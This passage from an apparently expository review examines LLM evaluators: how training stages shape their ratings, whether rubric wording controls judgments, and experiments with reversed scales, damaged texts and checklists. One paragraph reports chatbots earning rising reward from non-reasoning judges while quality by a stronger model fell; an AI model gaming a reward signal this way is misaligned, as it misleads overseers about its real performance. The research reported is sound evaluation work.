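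So pretraining alone makes a model's probabilities a rough guide to quality. However, the small effect of the instruction fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, *Evaluate as You Desire*. If naming the criterion changes the result by only one or two hundredths, the model is mostly measuring some general kind of quality, regardless of which criterion the researcher names.

The wording of the criterion did matter a great deal in one experiment. When researchers asked a mid-sized GPT-3 model whether a chatbot's response was interesting, its scores correlated at 0.31 with people's ratings of interest (0.37 in the paper's appendix). When they asked instead for "an interesting response that is specific and engaging", the correlation rose to 0.49. But people tend to rate a response as more interesting when they also find it specific and engaging, so the longer question may just have been a better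 measure of how good a response was in general.

### Examples in the prompt

*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a compact formula for a prediction made with examples:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid d_1, d_2, \dots, d_K, x)$$

Each example $d_i$ is a pair, such as a story and its score. Here *x* is only the new item, and the model draws its answer $\hat{y}$ from probabilities that depend on the item and all *K* examples.

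A well-known theory of why this works comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually keeps to one subject and one style, so a model that works out early on what kind of document it is reading can predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues argue that a model treats a prompt full of examples in the same way. It infers what the examples have in common, which they call a latent concept, and continues accordingly. If *c* stands for the concept and *x* for the whole prompt again, then

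$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The model's prediction is an average of what it would predict under each concept, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept.

Suppose a prompt contains scored stories but doesn't name the criterion, and the model initially considers grammar and enjoyment equally likely. The first example is an exciting story full of grammatical mistakes, with a score of 5. If such a story gets a 5 with probability 0.6 when people rate enjoyment and 0.1 when they rate grammar, the probability that the criterion is enjoyment rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 97%. On this account, the model uses the examples to identify which criterion to apply, among those it can already judge, rather than to learn what makes a story enjoyable.

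Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial documents. The networks learned from examples in the prompt and reproduced some oddities of large models. For instance, the order of the examples affected the results, and a prompt without examples sometimes worked better than one with a few.

Researchers dispute whether large language models work this way. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes several later papers that extend the Bayesian account, including one that found that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, imitate a Bayesian predictor. But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence against the account. If a Bayesian learner generates examples from its own predictions and adds them to the prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average, as long as the order of the examples carries no information. Researchers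 found that language models violate this rule. The theory may therefore be a useful approximation rather than a description of what the models compute.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested what a model takes from the examples in its prompt by replacing their correct labels with random ones. Performance barely dropped across 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that examples help largely by showing which labels are possible, what the texts look like and what format the answer should have, rather than by showing which label goes with which text.

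Later experiments qualified this conclusion. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that positive examples were labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly kept answering with the original labels, but the largest ones could answer with the swapped labels. Large models can evidently learn from how examples are paired with labels when the pairing contradicts the answer they would otherwise give.

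### Examples for LLM evaluators

In experiments with LLM evaluators, examples seem to help most with the form of the answer and the use of the scale, which is fairly consistent with this account.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers to each of 80 questions, then to compare them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 chose consistently in only 65.0% of cases, partly because it often favoured whichever answer came first. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised consistency to 77.5%.

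GPT-4 is very unlikely to have learned what people prefer from the examples, because it had written the judgments in them itself. But the examples did include all three possible verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A tie was often reasonable in this test, since both answers to each question came from the same model, GPT-3.5. If the examples made GPT-4 more likely to declare a tie, it would have become more consistent without becoming better at telling good answers from bad. Zheng and colleagues warn that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. They left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because the longer prompts cost four times as much.

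In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), the researchers added one example for each label, taken from items on which the human raters had agreed. This barely improved the models' agreement with people, with a few exceptions. The most striking was Claude 3 Sonnet's rating of fluency in the SummEval news summaries, where agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%. Picking one of five scores at random would give about 20% agreement, so at 4.5% the model was probably using a different part of the scale from the annotators, which a few examples can correct.

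Adding more examples has given mixed results. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports only marginal gains for GPT-4o-mini with up to 80 human-rated examples, though the researchers tested this on a single split of their data. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that the quality and consistency of GPT-4o's evaluations improved significantly as the number of examples grew. Those examples were evaluations of similar answers that a model had made earlier without examples. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4, and both results suggest that a model can benefit from examples that contain no new human judgments.

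The effect of adding examples to the prompt is hard to predict for small models. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), four small models checked texts against compliance criteria. Adding five annotated examples per criterion raised agreement by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 percentage points for three of them. For the fourth, Qwen3 1.7B, agreement fell by 0.2 points overall, but it rose by 43.7 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. With only 44 cases, much of this could be noise, but a researcher who adds examples should still check the result for each criterion separately.

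### Instruction tuning

Given a story and the question "How enjoyable is this story?", a model with only pretraining may well continue with a second question, because questionnaires contain lists of questions. Instruction tuning makes an answer much more likely. Developers write an instruction for each of several existing datasets and train the model to produce the correct answers. They then test it on kinds of tasks left out of training. Well-known collections of tasks with instructions include FLAN and the collection used to train T0, both from 2021, and Super-NaturalInstructions, from 2022, which has more than 1,600 tasks.

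Many instruction-tuning tasks are close to annotation. People labelled the texts in many of the original datasets, so training on them teaches a model to reproduce annotators' labels. FLAN and T0 were both trained to decide whether a review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing, and Super-NaturalInstructions has a category for evaluating the quality of text. A model that can rate a story after such training isn't necessarily generalising from unrelated tasks.

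Instruction tuning wasn't enough for T0, whose ratings were close to random when Chiang and Lee gave it the same form as their teachers. It may not be necessary for scoring texts by their probability. FLAN-T5, the one family in the GPTScore experiments whose main feature is instruction tuning, gained nothing on average from instructions about the quality of one set of news summaries, while GPT-2 gained a little. But FLAN-T5 also has a different architecture, which may explain this result.

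For answering a question about a text, instruction tuning seems to matter much more. Spangher and colleagues compared two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, each in a base version with only pretraining and an instruct version with further training. All four versions used 24 criteria to rate research papers, stories, and public comments on proposed regulations. As a check, the researchers mixed in texts made of shuffled words and calculated how often a real text scored higher than a shuffled one. Chance is 50%, and they required at least 80%.

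| Gemma 3 12B | Papers | Comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75% | 47% | 63% |
| Instruct | 99.9% | 81% | 100% |

The base version of Gemma failed this very easy test in all three fields. The base version of Llama did better, but gave only scores of 0 and 10. Llama's instruct version wasn't much more useful, since it gave the same score in 95% of its ratings of stories. Rewriting the instructions to suit each model hardly helped the base version of Gemma.

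A base model of this size can't apply a rubric at all, so comparing it with the instruct model mixes two effects: the instruct model has learned to do the task, and it may also have learned something about the field. Spangher and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the extra training taught the models what makes a good paper or story. Much larger base models might behave differently. And since the instruct versions went through several kinds of further training, the experiment doesn't show which kind made the difference.

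### When the instructions go against habit

Showing that a model follows a rubric is harder than showing that it agrees with human annotators. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out that the standards in most tests of LLM evaluators match what a model would have learned in training anyway. A model could therefore agree closely with annotators while making little use of the rubric. To find out whether it follows the rubric, researchers have to change the rubric and see whether the ratings change accordingly.

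Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether models follow the rubric by reversing the rating scale. In one version of the prompt, 5 meant excellent and 1 meant poor. In the other, the numbers were swapped but the descriptions of each level stayed the same. A model that follows the rubric should give a text it considers excellent a 5 in the first version and a 1 in the second. The researchers subtracted the reversed scores from 6 to convert them back, then counted how often the two results matched. They also ran the normal version twice, because a model can give different scores even when the prompt stays the same.

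On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when it received the normal prompt again, but in only 80.8% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. In 30 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five sets of texts, reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than two percentage points beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. Larger models weren't reliably better; the larger of two Qwen3.5 models lost more agreement than the smaller one on four of the five sets.

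These results show that the models mostly followed the rubric. If they had ignored it and always given good texts high numbers, the converted scores would have disagreed far more often. But a high number usually means "good" in the text that models learn from, and this association probably pushes some ratings in the wrong direction. A human annotator who skims the form might make the same mistake.

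### Human feedback

After instruction tuning, developers often use RLHF, which trains the model further with scores from a reward model. Zheng and colleagues expect GPT-4 to be a good judge because models trained with RLHF "already exhibit strong human alignment". They show that GPT-4 often agrees with people, but they don't test whether RLHF is the cause.

RLHF trains a model to write answers that people like, which doesn't necessarily make it good at judging answers written by others. The training may well improve both skills, since the model has to learn which features of an answer people reward. But RLHF trains only the reward model to compare two answers, and developers usually keep that model separate from the one that writes them.

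In the GPTScore experiments, Fu and colleagues compared two 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the second on human feedback. Fu and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 did worse in most of their tests, which they call a reason to study training on human feedback further.

The finding depends heavily on the type of text. For whole conversations with a chatbot, text-davinci-001's ratings had an average correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings, compared with only 0.14 for text-davinci-003. For single responses, the averages were 0.38 and 0.33. Text-davinci-001 was ahead on 17 of the 18 criteria for conversations and responses, which make up almost half of the 37 combinations. Text-davinci-003 was significantly better on summaries. It was also slightly ahead on the overall quality of translations when the prompt contained no examples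 (0.328 against 0.326), but with 12 examples text-davinci-001 rose to 0.391 while text-davinci-003 stayed at about 0.325.

Conversations were also the only material for which the researchers changed the method. They gave the model the conversation with a question such as "Are the responses of AI interesting?" and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score, instead of the probability of the chatbot's words. One of the questions was whether the responses were "generic or specific", which "Yes" doesn't answer. This version of the method was the closest to asking for a rating, and text-davinci-003 did worst with it.

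One possible explanation is that training on human feedback made the model overconfident. If it answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.99 or more for nearly every conversation, the ranking depends on tiny differences that may mean very little. Its answers would still look reasonable, but their probabilities would no longer separate good conversations from very good ones. Fu and colleagues didn't test this. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model, so human feedback isn't the only difference between the two models.

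Training on human feedback could also make scores worse when the score is the probability of a whole text, because it makes a model favour a particular style of answer. A good summary in a different style then becomes less probable, although the model might rate it highly if asked. The weak GPTScore results for text-davinci-003 are therefore poor evidence about how well it would rate texts when asked for a score. When Chiang and Lee asked the same model for scores, it rated human-written stories above those by GPT-2.

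Researchers have tested the contribution of human feedback less than any other part of the usual explanation. To test it properly, they would need to give the same rating task to versions of one model saved before and after RLHF, with everything else unchanged.

### Judges trained to reason

The three kinds of training discussed so far produce a general assistant that can also rate texts. Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models specifically to judge, rewarding reasoning that leads to the right verdict.

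Reasoning can affect a rating because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, including what it has just written. If *r* is the reasoning and *y* the verdict, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

A model that first writes that one answer contains an arithmetic mistake is more likely to choose the other answer. Training can make useful reasoning more likely and strengthen the link between the reasoning and the verdict.

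In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge which of two answers was better, using pairs that the researchers could label without asking people. For 5,000 maths problems, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For 17,000 requests that users had sent to chatbots, they had a language model write a distorted version of the request and answer that instead, which produced an answer likely to be worse. The model in training wrote several judgments of each pair and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The training made judgments that scored above the group's average more likely. The models learned to list criteria, work out their own reference answer, and check each answer for mistakes.

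The researchers started from two Llama models that already followed instructions. The table shows how often the models picked the right answer before and after training; random guessing would score 50%. In the first test, one answer was objectively correct, and in the second, the right answer was the one a person had preferred.

| Model | Correctness, before | Correctness, after | Human preference, before | Human preference, after |
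|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 54.7% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 70B | 65.7% | 72.9% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The larger model became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people like. This makes sense, because a model can find errors by checking a solution step by step, but it can't use that method to tell whether readers will enjoy a joke. The training pairs also contained no human preferences. Having the trained 70B model judge each pair 32 times and taking the majority verdict added less than one point on either test. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason about problems in general, scored 76.5% and 68.0% without any training as a judge, so part of the skill seems to carry over from ordinary problem solving.

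*JudgeLRM* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, because training on example judgments had not worked well enough. It prompts the model to reason step by step, score two answers from 1 to 10, and avoid bias from order, length or style. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that models can develop this kind of reasoning without seeing any examples of it, as J1 also suggests.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the examples. In its experiments, judges trained only by reinforcement learning did worse than judges that first studied a stronger model's reasoning, and the researchers call access to that reasoning essential. They also used the judges to train chatbots. Chatbots trained with judges that didn't reason earned increasing reward from those judges while their scores from the stronger model fell. Chatbots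 trained with reasoning judges kept high scores from the stronger model as well. But the judges had learned from that same model, so the result shows that they passed on its standards, not that people would have preferred the chatbots' answers.

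## The flexibility argument, premise by premise

A researcher can ask a language model to judge almost anything, because it takes instructions in words. This is the main argument for using one in place of annotators, and Fu and colleagues made it early. They complained that adapting existing metrics to new qualities took companies too long. With GPTScore, they wrote, people could evaluate what they wanted "simply by natural language instructions". Their criteria range from grammar to whether a chatbot has a likeable personality.

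Later papers make the same point. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, credit LLM evaluators with "high flexibility" because researchers can choose the rubric and the range of scores. The survey by Li, Dong and colleagues builds the idea into its definition, where the criterion is just another input. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Words can describe an annotator's task.
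2. A model trained to follow instructions can do a new task from words alone.
3. When the words change, the model's judgments change to match.
4. The judgments agree with annotators' judgments closely enough for the purpose.

If all four hold, one model can replace annotators on any criterion, on any scale and in any form of output.

The first three premises show only that a rater is flexible. A bright teenager could take the form that Chiang and Lee gave their English teachers, rate 200 stories for enjoyment, and switch to grammar when asked. That wouldn't show that the teenager's ratings could replace the teachers'. Establishing this requires comparing the two sets of ratings, which the premise about agreement calls for.

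A model can also agree with annotators without being flexible. Well-written texts tend to be good in several ways at once, so a model that rated general quality regardless of the question would agree fairly well with annotators on many criteria. GPTScore achieved most of its correlation with human ratings even when the prompt named no criterion. A researcher who measures only agreement may therefore not notice that the model's ratings don't depend on the question until it rates a text that is good in one way and bad in another, such as one that is accurate but dull.

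Current models can clearly do new tasks from a description because of how they were trained. The premises about describing the task and changing the words are more doubtful.

### Putting the task into words

Some annotators get very detailed instructions. Son and colleagues wrote 90 questions, mostly about Korean culture, each with its own rubric and a model answer. Fifteen annotators then rated chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 and had to justify every score. All of this material would fit in a prompt. But five of the annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew things about the project that weren't in the instructions. Even with these instructions, pairs of annotators differed by more than two points on 8% of the answers.

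Annotators also bring training and habits to the task. Karpinska's teachers needed practice to settle into the scale, and their form didn't specify where they should settle. Clinicians bring even more training and habits. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes two children from a set of simulated emergency cases, which GPT-4.1 scored for severity from 1 to 4. One child had no pulse and was not breathing. The other was bleeding from the ears but had a pulse and made eye contact. The model gave both a 4, while the clinicians gave the second child a 2. To correct this in the prompt, someone would have to explain how to weigh bleeding from the ears against a pulse and eye contact, and do the same for every other combination of symptoms that matters.

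People writing the instructions often don't yet know what to include. Chopra and colleagues watched 12 people who used LLM evaluators at work as they tried to improve a model's scores for essays, CVs, products or patients. The participants discovered their criteria gradually by looking at scores they disagreed with, a process that earlier research calls criteria drift. Some also knew what they wanted but couldn't express it, including one who said, "I don't know how to phrase this."

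The obvious reply is that people can write down unstated norms once they notice them. A rubric, a model answer and some scored examples can convey much of what an annotator learns in training. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. In its main task, an AI agent inspects a made-up cloud computing system and reports its security weaknesses. The researchers planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a checklist for grading the reports, and the researchers then showed it 36 reports with both the correct pass-or-fail verdicts and the checklist's verdicts. From these it inferred that advice on fixing the weaknesses was optional, and that a report should mention every real weakness, including any that the checklist's author had not foreseen. The revised checklist caught every report that left out an unforeseen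 weakness.

However, the norm got into the checklist only because someone had labelled reports first. When a model reviewed the revised checklist without labels, it deleted the check for unforeseen weaknesses as "vague", and the checklist then caught only 8% to 25% of those omissions. *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that also suggests models are poor at guessing what people care about. GPT-3.5 proposed criteria for 252 everyday writing tasks, and experts rejected 79% of them as unnecessary or invalid. For a brief description of a film category, the model proposed creativity and tone but left out conciseness.

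So people can put much of an annotator's task into words, but this takes work, including some annotation. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tries to make the rest of that work more systematic. Its method fixes the interpretation of each criterion before scoring, ties each score to evidence in the text, and adjusts the scores to match how people use the scale. Leaving out any of these steps made the results worse, although the full method didn't help on every dataset.

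### One answer, two criteria

Testing whether a rubric's wording controls a model's ratings is harder than it looks. Suppose a library user asks what to bring to renew a card, and the correct answer is photo ID, proof of address and £2. A researcher asks a model to rate three answers from 1 to 5, first for brevity and then for completeness. On the brevity rubric, an answer with no unnecessary words gets a 5 and one that is mostly padding gets a 2. On the completeness rubric, an answer that lists all three items gets a 5 and one that lists a single item gets a 2.

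| Answer | Brevity, by the rubric | Completeness, by the rubric | Either question, if the model rates general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Photo ID." | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| "Photo ID, proof of address and £2." | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "Thanks for getting in touch! Renewing a card is quick and easy. You'll need photo ID." | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the model gives the answer "Photo ID." a 5 for brevity and a 2 for completeness, it has probably used two different standards. If it gives a 3 for both, it may have treated the two questions as one. But ratings of a single answer are weak evidence, because the model might treat two words as too curt for a 5 on any question.

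Comparing answers is more informative. The second answer adds the missing items and almost no length, so only the completeness score should rise. The third adds padding and no information, so only the brevity score should fall. If the completeness score changes too, the friendly tone or the extra length is affecting it.

The last column shows why agreement with people can't establish whether a model is following the rubric. A model that rates general quality ranks the three answers for completeness in the same order as the rubric does. A researcher who had only the completeness scores would find a perfect rank correlation and might conclude that the model was following the rubric. And a model that passed all of these comparisons could still disagree with annotators, who might think "Photo ID." is rude rather than brief.

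### Damaging one property at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had noticed something odd in GPT-3.5's ratings of the SummEval news summaries. Its scores for one criterion sometimes matched people's ratings of a different criterion better than their ratings of the same one, and its scores for different criteria were much more alike than people's were.

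To find out why, they had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables in 18 ways, each meant to affect one property and leave the others alone. Forty annotators checked a sample and, when they had detailed definitions of the criteria, agreed with the researchers 94.4% of the time about which criteria the damage affected. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria. The table shows how far its average score fell on some of these criteria, and the score that should have fallen is in bold.

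| Damage | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
| A sentence removed | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

The model handled spelling mistakes reasonably well. It lowered the grammar score about three times as much as the others, though the others fell too, and a spelling mistake doesn't make a text less informative. With conflicting facts, it barely distinguished between the criteria, and took 2.78 points off for grammar even though the grammar was fine. With reordered or missing sentences, it hardly changed any score, even the one that should have fallen.

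The researchers tried to fix this by telling the model to consider only the criterion in the prompt, but this helped only slightly and inconsistently. When they left the criterion blank, the model still gave much lower scores to texts with bad grammar or contradictions. It seems to have applied a default standard of quality whatever the criterion. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others unchanged.

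Both models are now old. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven more recent evaluators with much smaller edits. The evaluators had to judge whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. If the claim was that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an edit could extend it to all basins or say that the method substantially and consistently improves performance. Other edits changed only the style or layout. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

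The researchers measured two probabilities. If *J(x, c)* is the verdict on text *x* under criterion *c*, and *Tx* is the text after an edit, then

$$S = \Pr[J(x,c) = J(Tx,c)] \quad \text{for edits that should not matter}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x,c) \neq J(Tx,c)] \quad \text{for edits that should}$$

A good evaluator needs a high *S* and a high *R*. A model that gave every text the same score would have a perfect *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, so a test of steadiness alone would rank it first.

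The seven evaluators rarely changed their verdict when they shouldn't (average *S* of 0.945), but they missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it (average *R* of 0.319). All seven detected a widened claim more often than a strengthened one. *R* is low partly because the researchers asked for graded scores and set the cutoff between verdicts to keep *S* at 0.90 or above. A different cutoff would catch more real changes but raise more false alarms. Even so, an evaluator that misses most small changes in the quality it is rating can't be applying the criterion very closely.

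### Adding detail to the criterion

If the words control the judgment, more precise words should produce better judgments. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2024) tested this on eight datasets with 34 criteria, comparing four methods with increasing amounts of instruction. The first gave no instructions and used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The second asked the model to rate general quality, the third named the criterion, and the fourth gave the full rubric.

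For GPT-4 Turbo, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.414 when the prompt asked for general quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it included the full rubric. On average, the rubric added almost nothing beyond naming the criterion, but it did help with some criteria, including how engaging a text was, unusual qualities, and the quality of reasoning.

Hu and colleagues found much the same with GPT-3.5. They described each criterion in five ways, from a bare term to a list of what earned each score, and got nearly identical ratings. The main exception was "non-hallucination", an uncommon term for not adding unsupported information. They suspect that the model relies on the meanings it learned in training for words like "fluency". The human annotators, who had little experience of rating text, did respond to the different descriptions.

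This doesn't prove that models ignore rubrics, since a rubric that explains fluency in the usual way may simply have nothing to add.

More detail can also make ratings more consistent without making them better. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions made scores vary much less between differently worded prompts, but barely improved the models' ability to tell better texts from worse ones. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), adding a rubric changed the accuracy of three models by −0.25, 0.54 and 3.28 percentage points. Adding a reference answer raised accuracy by 2.67, 4.74 and 3.12 points, so it helped two of the three models much more than the rubric did.

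Chehbouni and colleagues compared three versions of the SummEval fluency question, and the differences in wording could change the scores. The study that used its own definition asked models about errors in grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. The sentence "The reopening of the pool by the council is an event that will occur on Friday" is grammatical and correctly spelled, so it might well get the top score in that study. One of the original annotators, who had to decide whether it was well written, would probably mark it down.

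If models follow the wording of a definition closely, the three studies measured three different things, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others. If models mostly react to the word "fluency", the differences matter less, but then the definition isn't controlling the judgment and changing it doesn't provide the promised flexibility. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 mostly reacts to the term itself, at least when the term is familiar.

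### Several criteria in one prompt

Researchers often list several criteria in one prompt and also ask for an overall verdict. Unless the prompt gives weights, this leaves the weighting to the model. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied this in Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a language model compares chatbots' answers to 500 questions with GPT-4's answers. They asked the judging model for an overall preference and a separate preference on each of five criteria, without saying how to combine them.

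The chatbots' overall scores followed their style scores almost perfectly. Averaged over four evaluators, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the evaluators gave style and completeness far more weight than conciseness. That may be right, but the correlations don't establish it, because the chatbots with the best style may also have been the best in other ways, or the model's overall impression may have determined the style score.

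A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took the best chatbot's answers, damaged all of them in one particular way, and measured how much of its score the chatbot lost. GPT-4o-mini was the evaluator.

| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

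On these figures, sarcasm counts against an answer about seven times as much as a serious factual error. Most people who list correctness among their criteria wouldn't want that. But the changes are hard to compare, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected a single fact. Extreme compression also removes content, which should lower the score for completeness. And GPT-4o-mini may have missed some of the errors because it didn't know the facts, in which case no weighting would have helped.

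A more direct check is whether a model's overall verdict follows from its own scores for the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to measure this. For each text *i*, it predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ from the scores $f_{i1}$ to $f_{ik}$ for the *k* criteria:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The coefficients $\beta_j$ take whatever values fit best, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. A second version of the equation lets the criteria interact. With the better of the two, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. Part of the remaining 90% could be random noise, but a reader who took DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores as the reasons for its verdicts would still be badly misled.

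The criteria can also affect one another. *Curse of Knowledge* found that models tend to give similar scores on every criterion even when a text is clearly weaker on some of them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the prompt. A simple precaution is to ask about each criterion in a separate prompt, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments. Code can then combine the scores with whatever weights the researcher wants. This takes one request per criterion instead of one per text.

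People also mix up criteria. Psychologists have known since 1920 about the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises a rater's scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the halo effect in models and in trained human raters of essays. It measured how strongly a rater's scores for different traits still moved together after allowing for essay quality and rater strictness. The models averaged 0.26, and the human raters ranged from 0 to 0.26, but the two groups had rated different essays. When the models rated the same essays as the people and the researchers analysed all the scores together, the people's figures rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, higher than the models'. Mixing up criteria is therefore a reason to doubt that a model follows its instructions, but not necessarily a reason to prefer a human rater.

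### Changing what the criterion asks for

The best test of whether a prompt's wording controls the judgment is to change the wording while keeping the rated text the same. In a discouraging early result, *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that better models were more consistent when the prompt changed but also difficult to steer. Consistency across prompts is desirable only when the prompts mean the same thing.

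For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with pass-or-fail criteria written by clinicians. They had a language model rewrite the criteria for 1,000 conversations to demand the opposite, so that an answer that passed before should now fail, and vice versa. The evaluator changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by one chatbot and 32.2% of answers by another. When the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the answer, the evaluator changed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

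These results are terrible, but they come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Also, reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose".

Newer and larger models do much better, although the weak result for the recent Gemma 4 31B shows that progress isn't uniform. In the reversed-scale test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini lost 24.9 percentage points of agreement on SummEval, while its successor GPT-5-mini lost only 4.2. For models sensitive to scale direction, Kim and colleagues suggest using both the original and reversed scales, converting the scores to the same scale, and averaging them.

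The strongest evidence that words can control the judgment comes from Asgari and colleagues, who used three current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. In one experiment, the models graded 24 correct security reports and 48 with a planted flaw. They passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports when they used six checks that a researcher had written for each system, but only between 0% and 4.2% when they used 12 checks that Opus had written. Sonnet rejected every flawed report with either list. The pass rates differed because many of Opus's checks were for things that the task had never required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access, and a report had to satisfy every check to pass.

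The models also did little beyond what the prompt asked for. When the researchers asked only for a verdict, without listing any checks such as one for completeness, all three models passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report with a missing finding, Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%.

These results seem to contradict Murugadoss and colleagues, who found that a full rubric made almost no difference. The models are newer, but the rubrics were also very different. A rubric for coherence mostly repeats the criteria the model would apply anyway. Whether a report recommends disabling anonymous access has a definite answer, and the model would never have made it a condition for passing without being told to. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that got a 5, the models' own standards reappeared. Haiku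 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

Following the words can even make a model agree less with people. The same researchers used 160 answers and summaries from RAGTruth, in which annotators had marked any information that the source didn't support. When asked for a simple verdict, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the answers that the annotators had found faithful and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With a list of ten checks, it caught 95.0% of the unfaithful answers but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed a check against conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported, because answering a question from several passages usually means drawing a modest conclusion, which the annotators had accepted. Sonnet followed the checklist, but the checklist was stricter than the annotators. When the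 researchers put the same ten checks into one paragraph and asked for a single verdict, Sonnet passed 75.0% of the faithful answers.

### A new prompt needs a new check

If changing the words can change the judgments this much, agreement with annotators under one prompt does not guarantee agreement under another. *PReMISE* (2026) sensibly treats one model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. A researcher can validate a formula like BLEU once for each kind of text, but needs to validate a prompt again whenever someone edits it.

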